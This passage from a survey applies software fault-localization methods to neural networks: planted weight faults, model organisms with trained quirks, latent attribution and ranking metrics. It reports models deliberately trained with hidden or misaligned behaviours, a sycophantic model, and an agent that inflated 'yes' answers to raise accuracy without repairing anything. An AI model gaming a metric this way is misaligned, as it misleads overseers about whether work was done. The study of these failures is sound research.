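Aluguvelly tested whether the agent failed because rounding had altered the weights in some other way. In the rounded models, Aluguvelly moved each damaged weight by the smallest step a 32-bit number allows. The agent again edited only damaged weights, and accuracy rose from 46.9% to 72.9% on a new set of test images. When Aluguvelly moved healthy weights this way instead, the agent did not edit the damaged ones and accuracy did not improve.

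The result was less clear for the second network, LFM2-VL-450M. With the leftover bits, the agent raised its accuracy from 55.5% to 72.5%, compared with 75.0% before the damage. After rounding, accuracy rose by about 4 points. Some of this model's factors were as large as 5.15, so the agent still noticed in four of six sessions that certain rows had unusual sizes, but it never found the noise without the leftover bits.

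In one session on a rounded copy, the agent reported no defect and multiplied the numbers representing the word "yes" by 1.075. This gained twelve correct answers but repaired nothing, because it only made the model more likely to answer yes. Judged by accuracy alone, the edit would have looked like a partial repair. Planting the faults let Aluguvelly tell such edits from real repairs by comparing each one with the original weights.

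Rounding doesn't remove every trace either. If you multiply the whole numbers by 1.4 and round, you never get 2, 5 or 9. Rescaled weights have similar gaps, but on SmolVLM the agent didn't look for them until Aluguvelly added a sentence to the prompt suggesting it compare such patterns across rows. The agent gained 19.7 points with this hint on six new versions of the model, compared with 0.7 with a placebo sentence about a different pattern.

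Aluguvelly wrote the hint knowing the fault, much as the developers behind Defects4J wrote tests knowing the fix. The hint also led to more needless edits. When the agent received healthy versions of the same six models, it edited all six with the hint and two without it.

It isn't known how often natural failures leave such traces. If a hardware error flips one bit of a weight stored in 16 bits, the result is still a 16-bit number, so there are no extra bits to find. Aluguvelly recommends that anyone who studies weight repair report the number format and include a rounded control.

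### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers who study internal concepts usually plant a behavior by training rather than by editing weights. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. The common method is narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on data about one subject.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject also leaves a trace in its activations, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first few tokens. When they steered the model with this difference while it answered unrelated questions, it wrote about the subject of its fine-tuning. For instance, they asked a model trained to love cats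 for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it offered "a cozy cat coffee".

They then had an agent based on GPT-5 try to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models when it had the activation differences and could ask each model five questions. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with fifty questions.

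Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because all the training examples share a subject and a model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. They tested this in three models by replacing the part of the activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's values. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A tool that does well on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting how narrow the training was, and may fail on a behavior learned during broader training.

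In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of planting the same behavior in a model. They used three harmless quirks: one group of models treated eight false claims about baking cakes as true, another favored Italian food, and a third mentioned submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They trained 61 models from two base models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3.

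They used three kinds of training data: sample conversations that show the quirk, synthetic documents that mention it, and pairs of answers that train the model to prefer the one with the quirk. They used each kind alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. The seventh, which they call integrated training, repeats a stage of OLMo 2's original training with some of the data changed to include the quirk. Of the seven, it is the closest to how a model might acquire an unwanted behavior naturally.

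They also trained 96 "students". Each student starts as a clean base model and learns from the answers of a "teacher", a model of the other type that already has the quirk. The student's training data doesn't include the documents or answer pairs that the teacher learned from.

A quirk that appears more often may be easier to find. AuditBench, a benchmark of models with hidden behaviors, had shown that the training method affects how hard a quirk is to find, but it did not hold the strength of the behavior constant. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The models based on OLMo 2 gave false advice in roughly 23 to 31% of answers about cakes, and mentioned submarines in about 75 to 81% of answers about military matters.

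One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It described how the activations differed from the original model's on prompts unrelated to the quirk. A second language model, which had not been told the quirk, read these descriptions and guessed the quirk. The table gives the average share of guesses that judges marked correct. It leaves out the few students whose teachers showed the quirk only because of an instruction in the prompt.

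| How the model acquired the quirk | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven training methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Learning from a trained teacher, any training method | 16.3% |
| Teacher trained on sample conversations | 28.9% |
| Teacher trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Teacher trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The other main tools were the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and steering with activation differences. The two lenses translate activations into the words they make more likely. Integrated training produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for nearly every quirk with the oracle and with steering, although there was one exception with the logit lens. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods varied with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model.

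Chance in training probably doesn't explain these differences, because the scores barely changed when Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in a different order. The source of the data mattered more. The submarine quirk was generally harder to find with steering and the logit lens when they taught it with synthetic data instead of adapted existing data.

Szablewski and colleagues also tested a remedy from Minder and colleagues, who had found that mixing in even a tenth as much unrelated data greatly reduced the traces of fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues recommended mixing in as much as possible. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount in eight comparisons with the activation oracle. Accuracy fell in two, rose in two and hardly changed in four. The two results may differ because mixing in the earlier experiment also weakened the false beliefs that the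 training was meant to instill, especially in a Llama model, so some of the traces may have faded because the beliefs were weaker.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly in this study. Szablewski and colleagues ranked latents in twelve of the Gemma models and had a judge mark those whose labels related to the quirk. They set a threshold for accidental matches by applying each judge to models with a different quirk. On general prompts, only one of the twelve models scored above the threshold. On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models did, but an investigator would have to know what the fault was about to choose those prompts. The results also come from a single autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, applied to one layer, so a larger one might do better.

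In these experiments, the same tool could look good or nearly useless depending on the planting method. The experiments do not show how hard it would be to explain a natural failure in a large model, because the models were small and the quirks harmless. The best results also generally required a copy of the model from before the training.

### Failures that nobody planted

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures by small open models on standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and office-style agent tasks. Most came from Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. Nobody had planted these failures, so there were no known causes to check explanations against.

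For every failure, Tan and colleagues looked for the first wrong token. Four language models proposed candidates, and people checked those that at least two models agreed on. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would lead to a correct answer. They called the difference between the failing model's scores for the two tokens the contrast, and used attribution to estimate how much each word of the prompt and each internal state contributed to it.

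In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The wrong token is the comma, and the replacement is "and". The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction contributed little against the comma. In a larger model, the same word clearly counted against it.

Tan and colleagues could use only 17.0% of the failures on the agent tasks, about 20% on coding and instruction following, and 40.7% in mathematics. On the agent and instruction-following tasks, they most often excluded a failure because they found no replacement token that led to a correct answer. This selection favors failures that depend on a single token. It leaves out many in which small errors build up over several steps, or in which the model couldn't have completed the task anyway.

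The researchers inspected the attributions for the usable failures by eye, and two of them checked the findings independently. They counted a failure as explained if they saw a recognizable pattern, such as too little weight on a relevant word or too much on an irrelevant one. By this standard, the attributions to the prompt alone explained most of the failures outside mathematics. Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the attributions through the model's layers. For example, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41, and wrote 0 after 1.4. The prompt contains no word that the model should have given more weight.

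A recognizable pattern is weaker evidence than a match with the known cause. Anyone who reads the request for an itinerary will expect the word "commas" to matter, so an attribution showing that the word had too little influence will seem convincing. They will have no such expectation about a wrong digit. The share of "explained" failures may therefore partly measure how easy it is to think of an explanation.

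Tan and colleagues do offer some evidence that doesn't depend on a reader's judgment. Hiding the prompt words with the highest attributions, about two on average, made the model stop preferring the wrong token, so those words did influence the mistake. In the instruction-following failures that larger models corrected, the instruction also counted more strongly against the wrong token. Neither result identifies which part of the model is at fault or what in its training caused the fault.

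### A checklist for a test set

Planted and natural failures have different weaknesses, so a test set for interpretability tools should include both. Four precautions would deal with most of the problems above:

- Plant each fault in several ways. For a trained behavior, this could mean sample conversations, integrated training and a student model, with the behavior equally strong in all of them. Report the results separately, because an average could hide a tool that works on only one kind.
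- Include models without the fault, and don't tell the tool or the investigator which they are. Some should be untouched, and others should have had the same kind of training on a harmless subject. Count how often the tool reports a fault in them.
- Add natural failures with a confirmed repair, meaning a change to the data, the training or the weights that removes the failure on new prompts. Keep the prompts that first revealed the failure separate from any that someone wrote after learning the cause.
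- Search for accidental traces before testing the tool. See whether a simple script can pick out the fault from number formats, the sizes of weight rows or activations on unrelated text. If it can, remove the trace, check that the model still fails in the same way, and test the tool on both versions.

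## Scoring internal concepts by suspicion

With a set of failing and passing runs, an investigator can rank the suspects by counting how often each was active when the system failed, or by changing each one and seeing what happens to the failure. Researchers have tried both methods on programs and on neural networks.

### Counting who was there

Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar are formulas that turn the coverage of a line into a suspiciousness score. They use four counts:

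- f, the number of failing tests that ran the line
- p, the number of passing tests that ran the line
- F, the number of failing tests in total
- P, the number of passing tests in total

| Formula | Suspiciousness score |
|---|---|
| Tarantula | (f/F) ÷ (f/F + p/P) |
| Ochiai | f ÷ √(F × (f + p)) |
| DStar | f² ÷ (p + F − f) |

Ochiai multiplies the share of failing tests that ran the line by the share of the line's runs that ended in failure, then takes the square root. In DStar, F − f is the number of failing tests that did not run the line, and each one lowers the score. The exponent can be any positive number. Pearson and colleagues used 2, and Eniser and colleagues used 3 when they applied the formula to neurons.

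Suppose a program fails four tests and passes ten. Line B ran in all four failing tests and in two passing ones. Its Tarantula score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2), or 0.83, and its Ochiai score is 4 ÷ √(4 × 6), or 0.82. The table adds three other lines.

| Line | Failing tests that ran it (of 4) | Passing tests that ran it (of 10) | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
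| B | 4 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 8.00 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.60 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Tarantula puts line A first because no passing test ran it. Line A would get the same score if a thousand tests had failed and only one of them had run it. It might only print an error message after something has gone wrong. As de Souza and colleagues note, a harmless statement in an error-handling block can look suspicious because only failing runs reach it. Ochiai puts line A third and DStar puts it last.

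If the program has only one faulty line, that line must have run in all four failing tests, so line A can't be the fault and Ochiai's order is better. But if there are several faults, line A could have caused one of the failures.

Ochiai came to software engineering from molecular biology, and another formula in the survey came from studies of plankton. All the formulas measure how closely two things are associated, so they can't distinguish a line that causes failures from one that just tends to run alongside it.

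In Pearson and colleagues' analysis of real faults, the choice of formula explained at most 2% of the variation in scores not due to the faults themselves. The choice may matter more for neurons. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compared three formulas on image classifiers. Ochiai and Barinel often picked the same neurons, but Tarantula picked different ones, especially in convolutional networks.

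When formulas disagree about a program, researchers can use the known fault to check which one was right. Eniser and colleagues had no network with a known faulty neuron, so they used an indirect check. They took images that a network classified correctly and altered them slightly to make the suspicious neurons more active. They reasoned that if those neurons really were faulty, the network should start making mistakes.

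In one network that reads handwritten digits, accuracy on the altered images was 23% when the ten neurons were selected with Tarantula and 75% when they were selected at random. In a network that classifies small photographs, accuracy was 20% with Tarantula, 79% with random neurons and 90% with DStar. By this measure, the neurons selected with DStar in the second network were less suspicious than random ones.

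This check measures a neuron's influence over the output. Increasing a neuron's activity can make a correct answer wrong even if that neuron did not contribute to the network's original mistakes.

### Changing a line and running the tests again

Mutation-based localization uses an experiment instead of counting. A tool changes one statement at a time and reruns the tests on each changed program, called a mutant.

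The program mid() should print the middle of three numbers. Suppose the tool changes line 7 to copy x instead of y. The failing test now passes and the other results don't change, which is strong evidence that line 7 is faulty. Suppose the tool then changes line 6, the condition that controls line 7, so that line 7 never runs. On the failing input 2, 1, 3, the program now prints 3 instead of 1, but the test still fails because the right answer is 2. On the input 3, 3, 5, it prints 5 instead of 3, so a test that used to pass now fails.

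The two best-known techniques, MUSE and Metallaxis, would score line 6 differently. MUSE counts only tests that switch between passing and failing. For each mutant, it takes the number of failing tests that now pass and subtracts a weighted number of passing tests that now fail. The weight is the total number of switches to passing across all mutants, divided by the total number of switches to failing. A statement's score is the average over its mutants. The change to line 6 fixed no test and broke one, so it makes line 6 less suspicious.

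Metallaxis counts any change in a test's outcome, including a change from one wrong output to another. It puts these counts into the Ochiai formula and gives each statement the score of its most suspicious mutant. The change to line 6 changed the outcomes of the one failing test and one passing test, so it scores 1 ÷ √(1 × 2), or 0.71. The change to line 7 changed only the failing test's outcome, so it scores 1.

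Pearson and colleagues tried six definitions of a changed outcome. Among mutation-based techniques, the choice of definition explained about sixteen times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of formula. These techniques also take much more computation than counting, because every mutant needs its own run of the tests. Analyzing 3,390 faults took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, or about 30 hours per fault, even after optimizations that had cut the time more than tenfold.

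Ablation is the nearest equivalent in a model to mutating code. It removes a latent's contribution or sets it to its average. But a mutation tool tries many changes to each statement and may find the correct code by chance, as in line 7. Ablation usually makes one change to each latent, so it can show that the latent contributed to a failure but does not search for a repair.

The investigator must also define what counts as a changed outcome. The measure could be the probability of the exact answer the model gave, or whether a grader would still call the new answer bad. If ablating a latent makes one bad answer less likely but an equally bad paraphrase more likely, only the first measure shows an improvement.

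### Estimating two million ablations at once

Dupre la Tour and Mossing use both kinds of outcome, the first to rank latents and the second to check the ranking. They take a prompt and an answer the model generated, called a completion, and record the activations in one middle layer as the model processes the prompt. They measure a latent's activity at a token by how far the activations extend in the latent's direction.

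They define a latent's effect as the change in loss after mean ablation, which sets the latent's activity at one token to its average over many prompts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the completion's probability, so if the loss goes up, the completion has become less likely and the latent had been supporting it.

Measuring this directly for two million latents and 148 pairs of completions would take 592 million runs, even if each run ablated the latent at all the prompt's tokens together. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead use a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line:

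estimated change in loss = −g × (a − m)

Here a is the latent's activity at the token, m is its average activity, and g is the slope, or the rate at which the loss changes as the activity rises. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the slopes for all latents, so 296 completions need only 296 such pairs of passes.

For example, suppose a latent's activity is 3 and its average is 1. For a completion that wrongly agrees with the user, the slope of the loss is −0.4, so more activity would make that completion more likely. Lowering the activity to its average would raise the loss by an estimated 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which would reduce the completion's probability to about 45% of what it was.

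But the latent might support any sensible reply to the prompt, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract the estimate for an acceptable completion. If the slope for that completion is −0.1, its estimate is 0.2, and the difference between the two estimates is 0.6. A latent that represents cars might support both answers to a question about a parked car, and most of its effect would then cancel out.

They average this difference over the tokens of each prompt as well as over the pairs before ranking the latents.

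Unlike Tarantula, the formula can also mark a latent as suspicious for being too inactive. If the latent's activity is below average and more activity would have made the bad completion less likely, both factors are negative, so the estimate is still positive.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish attribution from the slope alone. The slope identifies latents that could push the model toward a completion, whether or not they were active. For example, a latent for French might have a steep slope for a French completion, but if it was at its average level while the model read the prompt, its attribution is zero because it did not contribute. They also recommend using completions that the model itself wrote, since the aim is to find out what produced them.

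The method uses a single layer, so it may miss a cause that has its effect at another layer. It also uses only the activations on the prompt, so it may miss a failure that begins halfway through an answer, for example when the model makes a small mistake and then defends it. Finally, it uses only the direction of each latent, so two latents that point almost the same way get almost the same score, even if the autoencoder would activate only one of them.

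### When the estimate is wrong

The estimate fails where the slope changes too much, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the plateau of a sigmoid as an example. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Suppose a latent's effect follows this curve, its activity is 6 and its average is 0. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the formula predicts a change of 0.015. The real change is 0.5, more than thirty times as large. A latent strong enough to saturate its effect could therefore rank near the bottom of the list.

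*AtP* (2024) describes this problem in attention heads. When a head's attention is almost entirely on one token, the slope is nearly flat, so the estimate misses components that matter.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured such errors across 14 combinations of model and task by comparing the estimates with real interventions that replaced a component's activation with its value on a different input. For the five most important components in each case, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change, so the component itself was a poor guide to the error in its estimate.

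In one task, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". An attention head that detects repeated words was the seventh most important of the model's 144 heads. The approximation underestimated its effect by more than a factor of four and ranked it 27th, so an investigator who inspected only the top 20 would have missed it.

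Zhang and Wang propose a correction that also accounts for how fast the slope changes. It moved the head up to 12th place. It usually reduced the errors, but for one model it raised the average error from 22% to 47% because the change in activation was too large for a single correction. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention a similar remedy, integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points between the actual activity and the average activity, but they used the simple version.

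The simple version may be good enough for latents. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 latents in each of two layers of GPT-2 and found a correlation above 0.999 between estimated and true effects. One likely reason is that a single latent makes up only a small part of the activations, so removing it changes them only slightly, and a linear estimate is usually accurate for small changes. But they tested only one small model predicting one word. Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimated the probability of whole answers and did not report a comparison with real ablations.

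Such a comparison would be feasible, since ablating each of the top 100 latents for all 296 completions would take 29,600 runs. Also ablating a random sample from the rest of the two million would help to show how many important latents are outside the top 100, which testing only the top 100 cannot do.

### One latent at the top of two lists

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to two misbehaving models. OpenAI had fine-tuned the first to give inaccurate health information, and it had become misaligned more broadly, as in the earlier work on persona latents. They sampled it on prompts that sometimes led to misaligned answers and collected 35 pairs. The second was the model that sometimes wrongly validated a user's beliefs, for which they had 148 pairs.

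For the health model, many of the top latents were obviously connected with bad behavior. The words closest to them included "outrage" for the first latent, "murdering" for the second, "fraudulent" for the fourth and "satan" for the fourteenth.

They compared the top 100 latents by attribution with the top 100 by activation difference, which is how much a latent's activity differed between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one. They steered with every latent on each list, and with random latents to see how much change to expect by chance.

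In both case studies, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer the model toward or away from the bad behavior than the activation-difference list did, and the average effect was larger. The researchers expected this because attribution estimates a latent's effect, whereas a difference in activation may be a side effect of training. They expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, where many latents change for unrelated reasons.

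The two lists differ in what they contrast as well as in the score they use, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the score. The attribution list contrasts two answers by the same model, while the activation list contrasts two models. Some of the advantage may come from the closer contrast. A version of attribution that compared the two models would help separate the two effects.

The steering test also favors attribution, because both concern how the output changes when a latent changes. Steering does add information, since the model writes new answers and a grader judges their content, whereas attribution only estimates the probability of existing answers. But steering would count a latent as a miss if it reliably indicated the failure without controlling it, even though such a latent might be useful for monitoring.

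In both studies, the "provocative" latent ranked first on the attribution list and had the strongest effect of any listed latent when added to the well-behaved model. It increased misaligned answers by 53% in the first study and undesirable validation by 40% in the second. An investigator with only these results might conclude that the two failures have a common cause.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because nobody knew independently which latent, if any, was responsible for either failure. In the health study, the cause in the training data is known, but not which concept inside the model carries the effect. The experiments therefore show that attribution finds latents that strongly influence the behavior, but they can't show how often it ranks the true cause first, as an experiment on planted software faults could.

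Another explanation is that the provocative latent causes bad behavior in general, since the incendiary text it produces would probably score badly on many rubrics. Researchers could check this by applying the method to failures with no apparent connection to provocation, such as arithmetic mistakes or invented references. If the same latent ranked first again, its rank would be weak evidence about the cause of any particular failure. A better test would use a planted fault whose internal cause is known. For example, researchers could train a model to misbehave whenever a chosen direction in its activations is strong, then see where the method ranks that direction.

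### Buggy neurons and suspicious weights

Some researchers use the vocabulary of fault localization for neurons and weights, aiming to repair a model directly. In *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) present STAR, a method that locates and patches "buggy neurons" in models that write code. They count a failure when the model's most likely next token differs from the one in the reference answer.

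STAR scores a neuron by multiplying its activity by the slope of the output with respect to that activity. The activity is meant to capture how much the neuron contributed to the failure, and the slope is meant to capture how much changing the neuron could help. This resembles latent attribution, except that STAR doesn't subtract an average or compare against a good answer. STAR can first narrow the search to a few layers by disabling each layer in turn and measuring how much the loss changes, which is ablation on a larger scale. After selecting the neurons, it calculates a change to them that would move the output toward the right token.

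On tasks that each require a line of Python, STAR raised the share of tokens that CodeLlama-7B got right from 77% to 95%. An earlier repair method that patches one neuron at a time reached 83%, and ordinary gradient descent, which updates all the neurons, reached 91%. With OpenCoder-8B, STAR and gradient descent tied at 99.7%.

These figures measure whether the repair worked on the same examples STAR used to make it. They don't show whether the selected neurons were responsible for the errors. Testing that would require at least patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same way, but the comparisons were with other repair methods. The tie on OpenCoder-8B also suggests that a repair doesn't always require locating particular neurons.

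Gu and colleagues tested side effects separately, on examples not used in the repair. They measured generalization by how much the probabilities changed on examples with the same correct token, and specificity by how little they changed on unrelated ones. Both scores run from 0 to 1. On CodeLlama-7B, standard STAR scored 0.93 for generalization but only 0.11 for specificity. A version that changed far fewer neurons scored 0.01 for generalization and 0.99 for specificity, so it barely changed unrelated behavior, but the repair hardly carried over to similar cases. If a handful of neurons had been the common cause of these errors, patching them should have helped with the similar cases too.

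*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) assigns suspicion to individual weights instead. The study built 18 sets of failures from the natural errors of an image-classifying transformer, such as confusing one particular class with another.

RepTran first scores each neuron in part of the last layer. The score is the neuron's average activity on misclassified images times the difference between its variability on correctly and incorrectly classified images. For each weight, RepTran multiplies its neuron's score separately by the weight's influence on the output and by the slope of the loss with respect to the weight. The weighted sum of these two products is the weight's suspiciousness. A search algorithm then tries new values for the most suspicious weights to find a combination that corrects the errors and keeps the other answers right.

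Ishimoto and colleagues measured the repair rate, the share of the targeted errors that the repair corrected, and the break rate, the share of correct answers that it made wrong. They tested on images not used in the repair, but each set of failures had only 8 to 42 such images. Arachne, in the table, is an older repair method that uses the same two measures for each weight but no neuron score.

| How the weights were chosen | Weights changed | Average repair rate | Average break rate |
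|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| At random | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| At random | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The comparison with random weights is a strength of this experiment. Both conditions used the same search and the same number of weights, so the difference of more than 66 percentage points came from which weights were chosen. The suspiciousness score therefore finds weights through which the model can be repaired.

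But most of RepTran's advantage over Arachne came from changing more weights. When Ishimoto and colleagues let a version of Arachne choose as many weights as RepTran, the difference in repair rate was statistically significant in only one of eight comparisons. Yet the two methods mostly chose different weights, with a median Jaccard index of 0.13. For two lists of 472 weights, that would mean sharing about 109.

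Two largely different sets of weights therefore repaired the model about equally well. Using the repair rate to decide which weights were faulty would have confirmed both lists. The errors may depend on many weights, with each method finding some of them, or changing the selected weights may have compensated for a problem elsewhere. Ishimoto and colleagues had no list of known faulty weights to check either explanation against.

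## Measuring how good a ranking is

Suppose researchers train a chatbot to agree with users' suspicions and make this fault work through three known latents. A localization method then ranks ten latents and puts those three second, fifth and ninth. Software engineers score such rankings in several ways, and the choice of score can change which method looks best.

### One ranking, several scores

The simpler measures use only the first responsible latent on the list:

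- The EXAM score, as for programs, is its rank divided by the number of latents in the ranking.
- Top-k is the share of failures for which at least one responsible latent is among the first k.
- Wasted effort is the number of innocent latents that an investigator inspects before reaching it.
- The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by its rank. The average over several failures is the mean reciprocal rank.

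Average precision takes all the responsible latents into account. At each one, you calculate what share of the latents listed so far are responsible. If the responsible latents rank second, fifth and ninth, the shares are 1/2, 2/5 and 3/9. Average precision is the mean of these shares, and mean average precision is the mean of average precision over several failures.

| Measure | Calculation | This ranking | Average for a random order |
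|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM score | 2 ÷ 10 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| Top-1 | Second place is too low | No | Yes in 30% of orders |
| Top-3 | Second place is enough | Yes | Yes in 71% of orders |
| Top-5 | Second place is enough | Yes | Yes in 92% of orders |
| Wasted effort | One innocent latent comes first | 1 | 1.75 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Average precision | (1/2 + 2/5 + 3/9) ÷ 3 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

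This ranking places a responsible latent in the top three, but a random shuffle would do so 71% of the time, because three of the ten latents are responsible. By reciprocal rank and average precision, the ranking is slightly worse than a shuffle.

Suppose the same method ranks ten latents for a second failure and puts the only responsible latent last. For this failure, the reciprocal rank and average precision are both 0.1. Over the two failures, the mean reciprocal rank is 0.30 and the mean average precision is 0.26.

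Reciprocal rank changes a lot near the top of a list and hardly at all further down. A latent's reciprocal rank drops by 0.5 when it falls from first to second place, but by only 0.009 when it falls from 100th to 1,000th. The metric therefore suits an investigator who will read a few entries better than a program that can test hundreds.

### Ties and faults with several parts

Suppose the latents in places two to five of the first ranking have the same score. Two of these four are responsible, but the order within the group is arbitrary. Jones and Harrold's rule for Tarantula would give all four rank 5, the last place in the group. Pearson and colleagues would use the average place, 3.5.

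That average is too pessimistic, because someone who reads the four in random order will probably reach one of the two responsible latents sooner. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2018) therefore calculates the expected rank of the first faulty element. If t elements tie and f of them are faulty, the first faulty one is on average (t + 1) ÷ (f + 1) places into the group. In the example, that is 5 ÷ 3, or 1.67. One latent comes before the group, so the expected rank is 2.67.

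Henderson's *How to Evaluate Statistical Fault Localization* gives an equivalent formula and criticizes using the last place because this favors methods whose scores differ by tiny, meaningless amounts over methods that give the same elements equal scores. A method could therefore improve its result just by adding a little random noise to its scores.

Statements that always run together get the same score, as in mid(). Zou and colleagues suggest that these ties are why coverage techniques often fail to rank the faulty statement first.

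Attribution rarely gives two latents the same nonzero score, but it can give many latents a score of zero. On a single example, more than 390,000 of the 425,984 latents in Gemma-2-2B scored zero. If the responsible latent is one of them, its average rank will be above 200,000, and it would be clearer to report that the method did not find it.

A different complication is that faults often have several parts. About 76% of fixes to real bugs span more than one statement. Pearson and colleagues scored each technique for three situations:

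| Situation | What the programmer must find | Rank in the ten-latent example | EXAM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Any one faulty part | 2 | 0.2 |
| Average case | Half of the faulty parts (here, two of three) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | Every faulty part | 9 | 0.9 |

Their results were generally consistent across the three cases. The best case assumes that finding one faulty statement is enough, an assumption Soremekun and colleagues questioned. For a model, the planned repair can determine which case applies. An investigator who wants a warning signal may need only one of the three latents. But if the chatbot keeps agreeing with users' suspicions until someone subtracts all three, the worst case applies.

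### How percentages mislead

An EXAM score of 0.001 means the fault is within the first 0.1% of the list. In a program with 10,000 statements, that is rank 10, which a programmer could reach in a few minutes. Among two million latents, it is rank 2,000. A random ordering would put a single responsible latent at about rank one million on average, so rank 2,000 is far better than chance, but it is still further down the list than anyone will read.

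The score can also improve without any improvement in the method. Doubling the autoencoder's size by adding latents that are never active would halve the responsible latent's EXAM score without changing its rank. Henderson describes the same bias in software, where percentages make poor results on large programs look good. He also warns against comparing scores across levels of detail, such as statements and whole functions, and the same warning applies to comparing scores for attention heads with scores for latents.

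Zou and colleagues compared eleven techniques on 357 real faults from Defects4J. The table shows four of them, along with a combination of all eleven:

| Technique | Faults ranked first | Faults in the top 10 | EXAM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 16 | 156 | 0.033 |
| Metallaxis | 23 | 129 | 0.118 |
| MUSE | 24 | 68 | 0.304 |
| Stack trace | 20 | 38 | 0.311 |
| All eleven combined | 72 | 205 | 0.017 |

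MUSE put the fault first more often than Ochiai did, yet its EXAM score was nine times worse, because the score depends heavily on whether a technique misses faults by a thousand places or ten thousand. Zou and colleagues expect a developer to look at only the first five or ten entries and a repair tool to use about 200. They consider top-k more meaningful because differences in rank beyond those points don't matter in practice.

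The combination did well because techniques that use different kinds of evidence tend to succeed on different faults. Zou and colleagues trained a model to weigh the eleven scores, and it ranked three times as many faults first as the best single technique did. Investigators could similarly combine attribution with activation differences. They would need enough failures with known causes to learn the weights, and others to test the result.

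### One concept, several latents

An autoencoder may split what a person would call one concept across several latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this splitting and absorption among the drawbacks of learned latents. In absorption, a latent for a general concept stays inactive in some cases because a more specific latent activates instead.

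Near-duplicate latents can fill the top of a ranking. For example, the method of Dupre la Tour and Mossing would give almost the same score to eight latents that all represent conspiracy theories and point in almost the same direction. If these eight come first and the responsible latent comes ninth, a top-5 measure counts the ranking as a miss, even though the responsible latent represents the second distinct concept on the list.

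Splitting the responsible concept across several latents can also lower its rank. Suppose a concept raises the probability of a bad answer more than any other concept does, with a total effect of 1.0 divided equally among five latents. A method that ablates one latent at a time might give each a score of 0.2, and all five would rank below a latent unrelated to that concept that scores 0.3.

One remedy is to group near-duplicates before scoring, such as latents that point in nearly the same direction or are active on nearly the same texts. The method would then rank groups, and the investigator would ablate each group as a whole. Researchers should choose the grouping threshold before they see the results, since a loose threshold shortens the list and may merge latents that contribute to the fault with latents that don't. They can also report the ranks of individual latents to show how much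 the grouping matters.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

All the measures so far require an answer key. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares localization methods mostly without one. It has four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school science questions. Four of its five models are ordinary language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers trained the fifth to complete the name task with a circuit they had specified, so they do have an answer key for it.

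The benchmark has two tracks. In the first, a method looks for the circuit that performs a task, usually by scoring every edge, or connection between two components. The test keeps the highest-scoring 0.1% of edges, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%. It replaces the signals on all other edges with those from a different prompt, called a counterfactual, such as the same sentence with the names changed. It then measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer:

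faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with everything replaced) ÷ (preference of the full model − preference with everything replaced)

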